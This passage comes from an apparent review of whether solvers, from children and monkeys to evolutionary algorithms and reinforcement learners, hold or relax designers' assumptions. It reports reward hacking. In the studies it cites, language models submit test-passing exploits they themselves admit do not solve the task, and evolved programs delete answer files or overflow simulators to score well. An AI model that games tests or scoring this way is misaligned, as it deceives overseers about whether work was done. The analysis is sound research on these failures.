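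The constraint may have been weak in the five-year-olds rather than absent. In a version with pencils and straws, 60 percent of those who had seen the right object used normally chose it first, compared with 80 percent of those who had not. With 20 children in each group, this difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a small amount of fixedness that the experiment could not detect.

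Older children can reach an unusual solution after the usual one fails. *One Function One Tool*, a review of research on tool use, describes a task in which children had to pour water from a bucket into a tube to retrieve a ball. Six-year-olds had difficulty. Seven- and eight-year-olds did better, though they also started with the usual approach. They succeeded by giving it up when it failed and looking for another. An eight-year-old who does this has relaxed a constraint, but a five-year-old who turns the box over straight away may never have had one. Someone who saw only the finished solution could not tell these cases apart.

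### Monkeys that take the shortcut

A monkey can also find a shortcut that most people overlook, even after it has learned the longer route. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019) trained monkeys and university students to move a cursor to a striped square and then to a dotted square. A blue triangle then appeared, and moving the cursor to it earned a reward. In half of the 192 test trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and going straight to it also earned the reward.

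Of the 27 monkeys that completed the training, 19 took the shortcut straight to the triangle the first time they could, and all had done so by their eighth opportunity. Only one of 56 students took it the first time. By the end, 39 percent of the students had used the shortcut in more than 5 percent of the trials that allowed it. The students who used it at all typically started around the 43rd opportunity.

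The long sequence worked every time, so the students had not run out of ideas. Those who changed late did so without the repeated failure that is supposed to relax a constraint. Watzek and colleagues suggest that these students became more willing to explore, perhaps because they were bored or because the time savings added up.

Some students may have avoided the shortcut deliberately. In related experiments that Watzek and colleagues describe, about 30 percent of participants stuck to the long sequence even after watching a video of the shortcut. These people knew about the shortcut, but they may have believed the experimenter wanted the long sequence, or seen little reason to change. The students received course credit however they performed, while the monkeys worked for food. The students were also already very accurate with the sequence, and they made more mistakes when they returned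 to it after using the shortcut.

Watzek and colleagues expected monkeys to use the sequence more when it was easier to remember, but the monkeys did not. They now think the monkeys had probably encoded the sequence less firmly than the students had. Capuchins needed a median of 2,316 training trials and rhesus monkeys 1,008, while students needed 56, perhaps because they could put the rule into words. Monkeys also made more mistakes than students when only the sequence would work. However, the number of training trials an individual needed did not predict how often it used the shortcut, although one might expect it to if weak learning were the whole explanation.

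Monkeys may still form habits despite this result. In *Fairly flexible*, Russell, Buckley and colleagues (2025) report that findings about flexibility in other primates are contradictory, and that experiments often suggest captive animals form habits. The shortcut may also have required little flexibility. During training, the triangle appeared only when it was the correct next choice, so a monkey could have learned to choose the triangle whenever it was visible and the squares otherwise. That rule produces the full sequence when the triangle is hidden and the shortcut when it is visible.

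A monkey following this rule would use the shortcut at the first opportunity without reconsidering anything, because it would never have learned that the squares must come first even when the triangle is already visible. The experiment can't show that the monkeys learned this rule. But repeated failure in trials with a visible triangle could not have made the 19 that used the shortcut immediately drop a constraint, because they had not yet had any such trials.

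## What it means for a search process to hold an assumption

What an assumption does to the search is more informative than whether the solution is called insightful, because that label does not settle whether the solver had to give up an assumption. *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) points out that psychologists recognize insight in people largely by a reported "aha" feeling. Other animals can't report one, so researchers who study them look for a sudden solution that the animal did not reach by trial and error. An evolutionary algorithm fails the animal criterion because it works by trial and error, but a person who relaxes a constraint can fail it too.

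One way to describe a search is by its proposal distribution, meaning the probabilities with which it generates each possible candidate at a given moment. An assumption sorts the candidates into those that respect it and those that violate it. There are then four possibilities:

1. The assumption is absent. Nothing in the search corresponds to it, so violating candidates come up as often as they would if nobody had ever thought of it.
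2. The assumption is a hard limit. Violating candidates have a probability of zero.
3. The assumption is a soft limit. The search can generate violating candidates, but the assumption makes them improbable.
4. The assumption is only information. The search represents it as a fact about what the designer wants, but this does not limit the candidates it generates.

A solver holds an assumption when the assumption works as a hard or soft limit, and relaxes it when that limit weakens or disappears. Low probability alone is not a soft limit. Someone who hits typewriter keys at random will almost never produce a sonnet, but this isn't because they hold an assumption against sonnets.

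A solver can relax a limit and still remember it. People who accept III = III = III, for example, presumably still know how equations normally work. So if a solver knows the rule it is breaking, we can't tell from that whether the rule ever limited it.

### The bridge that nobody mentioned

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle, discussed by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), shows how the four conditions differ. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. The expected solution takes eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines someone who instead suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the questioner rules out bridges, this person, whom McCarthy calls "an inventive dunce", proposes a helicopter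 and then a winged horse.

Suppose a program plans journeys in a simulated valley with the river, the boat and a bridge, and picks its actions at random. It is as likely to step onto the bridge as into the boat. The program does not hold the assumption that everyone must cross by boat, so it would not be relaxing that assumption if it used the bridge.

A different program might use a representation that McCarthy takes from the computer scientist Saul Amarel. It describes each situation by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. Every move is a boat crossing. No sequence of moves includes a bridge, so the assumption is a hard limit, even though the program contains no statement about bridges. Amarel made the assumption when he chose the format, and the program would keep to it however often it failed.

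McCarthy wanted to explain how people get from the English text to something like Amarel's three numbers, since the text does not logically rule out another way across. He proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription, in which the reasoner conjectures that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the problem and common sense. The reasoner concludes that there is no bridge, but withdraws this conclusion after reading that there is one a mile upstream. New information can therefore remove a hard limit of this kind, whereas Knoblich and colleagues thought that repeated failure could be enough.

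With a soft limit, the solver might come up with a bridge once in every ten thousand ideas. McCarthy doubted that people work like this. He argued that they settle on the normal reading before they consider bridges or how probable bridges are. If he is right, the bridge has a probability of zero at first, even if the person thinks of it an hour later. An observer who recorded only whether the person thought of a bridge during the hour, and not when, could mistake this for a soft limit. But someone with a constant soft limit is as likely to think of the bridge in the first minute as in the last.

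The dunce is harder to classify. By the time he proposes the helicopter, he has good reason to know that the questioner wants a solution that uses the boat, so he probably knows of the assumption without holding it. But before he mentions the bridge, he may have lacked the assumption, or he may have held it and relaxed it while he was puzzling, and his delay is consistent with both.

Whether a person assumes there is no bridge can also depend on the setting. McCarthy notes that by convention a puzzle contains only the objects it mentions or implies, while someone who met these six people at a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

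Language models provide a real case of a solver that can identify what the designer wants and still do something else. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. One exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever the tests compare it with. In their illustration, a model asked to sort a list actually sorts it at training step 20. At step 40 it uses the exploit, and its reasoning treats this as a proper solution. At step 80 its reasoning is unsure whether the exploit counts. At step 140 it writes that the exploit does not solve the problem but will pass the tests, and submits it anyway. The exploit is the same at the last three steps, so only the reasoning distinguishes a model that seems to misunderstand the task from one that understands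 it and is not limited by it.

### Blindness is not the same as lacking an assumption

A blind search may still hold assumptions. The term "blind" comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention, in which people generate ideas without knowing which will work and keep those that do. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes two "connotations" that Campbell gave in place of a definition. The first is that the variations are "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence". The second is that correct trials are no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than particular incorrect trials.

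Taken literally, the second connotation excludes both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, because correct trials become more frequent as either search continues. In evolutionary algorithms, this happens even if each new mutation is as blind as the first.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines blindness more precisely. He describes an idea by its initial probability of coming to mind, its eventual usefulness, and how much the person already knows about that usefulness. An idea is blind to the extent that this prior knowledge is close to zero. Someone who applies the quadratic formula is not blind at all, because the answer is sure to be right. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had four possible arrangements and knew that one would fit, so Simonton scores his prior knowledge of each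 at about a quarter.

The main objection to this account is that human creativity is guided. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, gives the example of August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both come up with the ring and judge it. What made the idea likely to occur therefore overlapped with what made it likely to survive, which Kronfeldner calls coupling. Standard evolutionary biology has no such coupling, since being useful does not make a mutation more likely to occur.

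Kronfeldner separates three meanings of "blind". Variation is strictly random if every variant is equally likely. It is undirected if usefulness does not influence which variants occur. It is unjustified, Campbell's later preferred term, if nobody knows in advance whether the variant is worthwhile. Mutations are undirected but not strictly random, because some parts of the genome mutate more often than others. Kekulé's idea was directed but still unjustified, since he had to check it.

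Simonton replied that blindness comes in degrees, as it does in eyesight, and that his theory does not need the analogy with biology. Kronfeldner agrees that knowledge does not guarantee success, but thinks the theory becomes trivial if it calls guided guesses blind for this reason. Simonton concedes that the theory can now look like a tautology, because it follows from his definition of creativity as original, useful and surprising. He maintains that it still makes testable predictions. Kronfeldner seems right that the two sides mostly disagree about how to describe facts they both accept.

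Her distinction between biased and directed variation is useful here because a search can be heavily biased against some candidates without any information about what will score well. A program that chose Amarel's boat crossings at random would be blind, yet it could never generate the bridge. A blind search lacks information about success, but it can still hold an assumption, because that depends on which candidates it can or tends to generate.

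Gabora (2013) raises another difficulty for Campbell's account of human creativity. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each one changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches do not compete under a common standard. This is a good reason to doubt that artists work like evolutionary algorithms, but it does not apply to an optimizer whose scoring function stays fixed throughout the run.

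### How long an exploit should take

An optimizer can take a very long time to find an exploit even if nothing is holding it back, as a toy model shows. Let p be the chance that a proposal violates the designer's assumption, and q the chance that a violating proposal scores well. The chance that any one proposal is a successful exploit is then p × q. If the proposals are independent and p and q stay fixed, the average wait is 1/(pq) proposals.

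| Situation | p | q | Average wait in proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption, easy exploit | 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Soft limit, easy exploit | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Hard limit, easy exploit | 0 | 0.01 | Never, until the limit relaxes |
| No assumption, intricate exploit | 0.5 | 0.00000001 | 200 million |

Apart from the search with the hard limit, the search that takes longest to find an exploit is one that never held the assumption. Half of its proposals violate the assumption from the start, but almost none of those work, so it takes 200 times as long as the search with the soft limit. A late exploit therefore does not show that the search held a constraint, because the wait depends only on the product of p and q, and either could be small.

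In the model, a search whose limit is relaxed can also look much like one whose limit never changes. Suppose a search has a hard limit for its first million proposals, then the limit is removed and p jumps to 0.5. The search finds the exploit about 200 proposals later on average. A search with the constant soft limit in the table finds it at almost the same time on average. A single run could not distinguish the two, because individual waits vary widely. About 10 percent of searches with the soft limit would find the exploit within 105,000 proposals, and about 5 percent would need three million or more.

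The table has no row for knowing what the designer wants, because information doesn't change p unless it limits the search. Such knowledge might even shorten the wait, because a solver that understands both the intended task and the scoring can look for places where they differ, which would raise q.

Real optimizers learn as they go, so p and q do not stay fixed. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole. Models that exploited it more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Even with the same starting model, onset depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one, and the learning rate, which sets how much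 each update changes the model. Using a simulator to choose a better problem order let training run 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over.

Runs that start from the same model start with the same assumptions, so those assumptions can't explain why one run reached onset later than another. Onset differs from the wait in the toy model because it marks when an exploit becomes common, not when a run first finds it.

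First discoveries can come late as well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes language models that played a series of text games and kept a record of the earlier ones. The models that hacked often found the hack only after several games, including both wins and losses. A solver that was just trying different things would also need several games, so the delay alone doesn't show that the models had an insight after failing.

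### Removing the cues

If a feature of the problem evokes an assumption, removing that feature should change how the solver behaves. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a game in which the player must take a key to a door. They gave no instructions about the goal, and 120 people played each version. With normal graphics, people took 1.8 minutes on average to finish, and nearly all reached the key before the door. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, people took 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key first. With every cue about objects hidden, they took 20 minutes.

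Another version had misleading graphics, with dangers drawn as coins and ice cream, and the key and door drawn as dangers. People took 6.1 minutes, reliably longer than with the plain blocks. This comparison is the most relevant to constraint relaxation because the plain blocks only removed helpful knowledge, while the misleading pictures also suggested something false.

In a simpler game, new graphics increased the time people needed from about one minute to two. A reinforcement learning program that started from scratch took about 4 million actions with either set of graphics. This is good evidence that the program did not bring human ideas about ladders and princesses to the game, but it doesn't rule out other limits, since changing the pictures would not reveal a limit in the set of actions available to the program.

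Familiar wording can have a similar effect on language models. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, they can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models often failed these trivial versions and reused steps from the solution to the original. All of them did better when the same logic appeared in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. They could do the reasoning, so the familiar wording must have contributed to their failures.

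*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, running without extended reasoning, averaged 84.9 percent on 30 genuine riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. People scored 50.5 percent on the genuine riddles and 80.5 percent on the altered ones. Most of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick, so the form of a riddle can lead a solver to miss an obvious answer as well as an unusual one.

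Experiments like these can show that a cue evokes an interpretation, but not whether the interpretation then limits the search or just brings back a remembered answer. The models in the riddle experiment could reproduce some of the originals almost word for word, and the better they remembered a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version. One could present the missionaries and cannibals' river crossing as a practical travel problem instead of a puzzle. If the solver then suggested a bridge much more often, the puzzle format had probably been suppressing that suggestion.

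### Sampling the first proposals

A researcher can infer only the product of p and q from timing, but can often measure p directly by collecting proposals before the search receives any feedback. In the toy model, a thousand of these proposals would include about 500 violations if they came from the search for the intricate exploit, and probably none if they came from the search with the soft limit. The researcher could therefore tell the two slow searches apart before either had found anything.

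Showing that p is zero is much harder. If the true value were 0.0001, a researcher would need about 30,000 proposals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one violation. For a hard limit in a program's format, reading the code is better than sampling, because it can prove that no violating candidate exists.

A low p may mean that the assumption is suppressing violations, or only that violations are rare among all the things the search could produce, as sonnets are among random keystrokes. Samples also can't show whether the solver knows the rule, since a solver that knows it but isn't limited by it may propose violations as often as one that has never encountered it. The runs recorded by Deng and colleagues show that a model's behavior before training is a poor guide to when an exploit will take over.

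### Checking transfer

One sign that people have relaxed a constraint is that solving one problem helps them solve others that share it. The same test works for programs if the second problem requires a different exploit that violates the same assumption. For both people and programs, the test also needs an equally hard comparison problem that does not involve the assumption.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. This is weak evidence of relaxation, because the model could repeat the successful hack from its record of earlier games. Beigi and colleagues found stronger evidence when they blocked some of the exploits a model had been using. The model switched to others that still earned reward, so it had learned something more general than a single trick.

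The model may still not have relaxed a limit. A model that never held an assumption against cheating could learn from reward to look for weaknesses in the tests, and this habit would carry over to new tests in much the same way. It would help to measure the model's first proposals on the second problem before and after it finds the first exploit, since a model that already proposed violations freely had little to relax. A failure to transfer can be just as ambiguous, because an evolutionary algorithm that restarts from a random population carries nothing from one problem to the next, whatever limits its format imposes.

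### Probing internal representations

Researchers can also look for the assumption itself in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They record the activations and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some piece of information from them. If a probe can reliably predict whether an answer does what the designer wanted, the network contains information relevant to that distinction, even if the distinction never appears in its output.

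*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports probes of this kind for the ideas of a shortcut, deception, and being checked by an automated evaluator. For each idea, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in that idea and as little as possible otherwise. They used 60 pairs to find a matching direction in the activations, which correctly classified all of the remaining 20. So the models had some representation of these ideas. But the sentences were deliberately not about programming, and the result does not show that a model uses the idea of a shortcut when it takes one.

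Researchers have to interfere with a representation to find out whether a network uses it. Beigi and colleagues identified directions for judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and working out an exploit. When they removed all three, the model hacked less, while its ability to write programs remained largely intact. This suggests that the model used this information to find or choose exploits. Because they removed the directions together, the result does not show what knowledge of the intended task contributed by itself.

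The same method could test whether a model's representation of a rule acts as a soft limit or only carries information. If removing the representation made violations more common, it had been limiting the model. If violations stayed equally common or became rarer, the model had represented the rule without being limited by it.

A probe that detects nothing is weak evidence that an assumption is absent, because the network may encode it in a form the probe can't detect. Training can also change that form. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe for forbidden actions, fitted before reinforcement learning, sometimes became less reliable as training went on. New probes fitted to later versions of the model scored 0.97 to 0.98. The old probe alone might have led someone to conclude that the model no longer represented forbidden actions, when it had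 only changed how it encoded them.

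## Evolution and reinforcement learning from scratch

The claim that an optimizer never held the designer's assumption is most plausible when the program starts from random settings and receives nothing but a score. By definition, designers do not build such an assumption into the task, so it can only be in the program by accident. There are four places where it could get in:

- The encoding might be unable to express solutions that violate the assumption, like Amarel's three numbers for the river crossing.
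- The source of variation might rarely produce them. In an evolutionary algorithm, this means the random starting candidates and the mutations. In reinforcement learning, it means the untrained policy.
- The score might penalize them, so that selection or training makes them rarer.
- The environment, usually a simulator, might stop them from working.

If the assumption is in none of these places, the search did not start with it. Training can still make some behaviours rare later, but that would result from the program's own scores, not from the designer's assumption.

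In a random search, a solution that people find strange may even be the most common one. Lehman and colleagues describe small two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. A well-known design steers roughly straight at the light, but many of the evolved robots reached it by spinning. The search did not have to overcome a preference for driving straight to find this solution. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the classic design needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny share.

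People can also put a limit in one of the four places and later remove it. Several famous exploits appeared after someone removed such a limit, so it is easy to mistakenly credit the program with relaxing it.

### A walking robot that keeps its feet off the ground

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a method for helping a six-legged robot recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. The method first builds a large collection of gaits in simulation. After the damage, the real robot tries promising gaits from the collection until one works well enough.

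To make the collection varied, the team described each gait by the fraction of time that each of the robot's six feet spent on the ground. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites then looked for the fastest gait for every combination of these fractions. Lehman and colleagues report that it found a gait even for 0 percent on all six feet, which the team had thought impossible. When the team watched the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

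Nothing in this search seems to have assumed that walking requires feet. The encoding could express the gait, since the algorithm produced it, and the simulator let the robot push against the ground with its elbows. The score depended on speed. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so it did not matter if the feet touched the ground while the robot flipped over.

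The algorithm kept a separate place for gaits with no foot contact. Each gait competed only with others that had the same pattern of contact, so a slow gait on the elbows could survive even if every ordinary gait was faster. Random changes may rarely have turned the robot over, which would have delayed the discovery. But upside-down gaits could be rare without any constraint against them, simply because they make up a tiny share of the possibilities.

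Calling this gait an exploit is a stretch, because the team asked for the fastest gait with no foot contact and got one. Lehman and colleagues count it as a legitimate solution. It is still a clear example of an assumption that existed only in people's heads, since the team's own search included the "impossible" case.

### A humanoid without a fall limit

A simulated humanoid later learned to move in a similar way, but here the task had originally contained a real limit.

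In the standard version of this task, a roughly human-shaped robot has to move forward as fast as it can. If its torso drops below a set height, the simulator ends the trial and returns the robot to the start. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this rule, a robot could walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash around, losing points for wasted energy. The algorithm scores each action by the reward that follows it, so the thrashing would make the good steps look bad.

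A policy could make the robot fall, but the same rule would end the trial before the robot could travel along the ground. If we treat complete gaits as the candidates, the rule was a hard limit in the environment, and gliding along the ground had zero probability however long training lasted.

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra et al., 2023) introduced an algorithm that searches for many different gaits that all perform well. The paper describes gaits by the share of time each foot is on the ground. In one gait, the robot jumps forward with its left foot on the ground 30 percent of the time and its right foot 22 percent.

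They then removed the fall limit to see what the algorithm would find. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had expected a contact time of zero to be impossible, since it would mean that a foot never touched the ground. Without the limit, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The contact time was close to zero for both feet.

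The researchers removed a constraint before the new gait emerged by deleting the fall limit, which ended a trial when the robot fell. The algorithm could not have removed it, however many trials failed under the old rule. The researchers still assumed that the robot could not move without its feet, but the program had contained that assumption only as a side effect of the fall limit.

The algorithm probably found the new gait without anything like a change of perspective. An untrained humanoid is likely to fall over in almost every trial, and under the old rule a fall ended the trial. Without the rule, the robot spent the rest of the trial on the ground, where the algorithm could build on any random movement that shifted the robot forward.

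Dharna and colleagues compare this gait with the six-legged robot's, and think it supports the view that creativity is the rule among both kinds of algorithm. A more modest explanation is that the two teams ran similar searches. Both looked for good gaits at every level of foot contact, so it isn't very surprising that both found one that kept the robot's feet off the ground.

### Circuits without an engineer's rules

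Engineers usually make digital circuits predictable by restricting how the parts interact. They divide a circuit into modules, limit the loops through which a part's output can affect its own input, and synchronize the parts with a clock. These restrictions help keep every signal clearly 0 or 1. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested what evolution would produce without them. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Its manufacturer intended the cells for digital logic.

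The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. A clock or a few external timing components would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither. The circuit had 100 cells, each of which responded within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated. Many people thought the task was impossible.

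Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells' functions and connections. Thompson began with 50 random strings. He loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. The next generation was an exact copy of the best string and 49 offspring, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

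None of the four places contained the engineers' rules. The encoding allowed loops, and a random string would almost certainly contain some. Mutation did not favour modular designs, and the score depended only on the output voltage. Because the candidates ran on real silicon, the environment included everything the transistors could physically do. The encoding did impose other hard limits, and the final circuit kept to all of them. For instance, cells could connect directly only to their immediate neighbours, and no string could join two outputs, a connection that might have damaged the chip.

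In Thompson's run, the population was already outside the digital rules before it had made any real progress on the task. The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, but part of the signal was also wavering faster than the chip's logic can switch, which is not how digital logic is meant to behave. Thompson's record gives no sign that the population followed the digital rules at first and then abandoned them.

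The output for the 1 kHz tone had become almost perfectly steady by generation 1,100. By generation 1,400, strange waveforms had replaced that steady output. They distinguished the tones better, but at generation 2,550 they would still have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last rare errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

The finished circuit needed only 32 cells. A few had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suggests that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He attributes the circuit's oddness to evolution, which "does not 'know'" what the chip's designers intended and uses whatever the transistors happen to do.

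In some earlier experiments, Thompson had built a digital assumption into the score, which registered only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. Those experiments failed. He concluded that evolution needs a score that rewards very small improvements, so he switched to measuring the average voltage. Thompson had to remove the assumption himself because the search had not overcome it.

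Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, describe this approach as relaxing constraints, accurately here, because they mean constraints on the design method. Human designers have to break a complex system into parts they can understand separately, then restrict how the parts interact. People who evolve circuits and select them by how the whole circuit behaves can drop those requirements.

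A related experiment produced a radio by accident. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Layzell evolved from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady, repeating signal. Oscillators normally rely on capacitors for their timing, but Layzell wanted to do without them.

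In his first attempts, he rewarded only oscillation. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so selection had almost nothing to work with. He therefore decided to reward any strong output, even noise. For a circuit whose output frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The target frequency is 25 kHz, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the final bracket rewards a frequency close to the target. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit scored only *a*.

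Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over a 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

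The researchers had assumed that the circuit would generate its own signal, and they built part of that assumption into the score. They chose the 60 Hz cut-off so that no circuit could earn the frequency bonus by picking up hum from the mains supply, which is 50 Hz in Britain. But the radio signals were above the cut-off, and nothing else in the score depended on where a signal came from.

Bird and Layzell point out that the writer of a simulation must decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. A simulated circuit could have received radio waves only if the writer had thought to include them. In the laboratory, almost anything nearby could become part of a solution. Some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, and some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

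### Changing the pictures

Inspecting how a search was set up can show that an assumption had no obvious way to enter it. The video game experiment by Dubey and colleagues comes closer to a direct test of whether a program starts a task with the same assumptions as people.

New graphics roughly doubled the time people needed to finish a simple game but made little difference to the program. The forty people who saw the original graphics needed about 3,000 actions on average, and the forty who saw the new graphics needed about 6,500. The program needed 4 million, more than 600 times as many as people needed with the new graphics.

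Dubey and colleagues also removed visual cues one kind at a time. The program's performance did not change reliably when they disguised what the objects were, hid which things were objects, or obscured which surfaces a player could walk on or climb. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which looks for the same visual patterns across the screen, so it tends to treat similar-looking things alike. A program that learns "from scratch" can therefore start with an assumption that people share, because someone built it into the network.

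The evidence is limited to one algorithm and a simple game. Some standard methods did not come close to finishing the game even after 10 million steps, so the researchers used an algorithm with a curiosity reward, which encourages it to explore. Even that algorithm could not handle the larger game used in their main experiments on people. Each result for the algorithm is an average of five successful runs. Five runs could easily miss a moderate effect, and if the new graphics had made more runs fail, the average would not show it.

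In another of their games, a human assumption led people to miss rewards. The game contained a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. Thirty people took the princess to be the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. It can't have overcome the idea that the princess was the goal, because it didn't learn anything. The people may not have been stuck either, since they had reached what they thought was the goal.

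### Exploits that arrive late

Some exploits look like insights from the outside because the search makes no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeds. The waiting-time model showed that a search can be slow without holding any assumption. In real systems, the delay often occurs because the exploit depends on other things that the search has to find first.

In a minimal example from Thompson and colleagues, a candidate consists of two bits and scores 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. No single change to 00 improves its score, but changing it to 01 puts it one change away from the winning candidate. Someone who watched only the score would see no progress and then a sudden success, even though the first of the two necessary changes happened while the score was still 0. With 20 bits that all have to be 1, no string is off limits, but only about one random string in a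 million would score 1.

Dharna and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2020. Two teams of agents learned by reinforcement in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden, and seekers earned it for finding them. The hiders learned to wedge blocks into the entrances of rooms and lock them in place. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. After more rounds, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, and "surfing" on it to the hiders' shelter.

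Box surfing works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are off the ground. They had this ability from the first trial, so training did not have to remove a constraint against it. But to surf, an agent must first get on top of a box, which requires knowing how to move boxes and climb ramps. Surfing also offered little advantage until the hiders had learned to build shelters and lock the ramps. Even a search with no assumption against surfing would therefore find it only after the agents had learned these skills.

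An optimizer can find an exploit almost immediately if the exploit needs little preparation. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that he expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The software applied so much force that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and sometimes registered as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. The search found this exploit without ever reaching an impasse.

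A more capable search can also find exploits that weaker ones miss. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time without leaving the first level. It hunted for and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. During hallucinations, other monsters change their appearance at random. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success.

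Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because it explored more effectively, thanks to extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. Because of these rewards, the agent did not learn entirely from scratch. Still, an agent that rarely eats a yellow mold has little chance to learn what happens afterwards, regardless of what it assumes about the Oracle.

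A sudden improvement is no better as evidence of insight. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, at one point scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues explain that one candidate had deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers, most of which had done nothing new.

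These explanations do not rule out that a late exploit sometimes involves a limit that weakens. A policy that has become good at one strategy may rarely try anything else, which could also delay an exploit. Researchers could test for this in hide-and-seek by saving copies of the seekers at different stages of training and placing each one on top of a box. If the early seekers pushed themselves around while on the box, they had lacked only a way to get onto it. If seekers from the middle of training did this much less than untrained ones, training had made the exploit less likely before the seekers found it.

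### What repeated repairs show

When designers discover an exploit, they usually fix the task and try again, which often produces another exploit. The first two cases in the table come from Lehman and colleagues, and the other two from Dharna and colleagues.

| Aim | First exploit | Repair | Next exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolve creatures that jump high | Tall towers that stood still scored well for the height of their centre of gravity | Score how far the block that started lowest rises from the ground | Tall creatures fell head first and swung that block into the air |
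| Remove digital organisms whose mutations make them copy themselves faster | Organisms recognized the test's fixed inputs and stopped copying themselves during it | Use the same random inputs as in the normal environment | Organisms used their speed-boosting abilities only some of the time, so that some passed the test |
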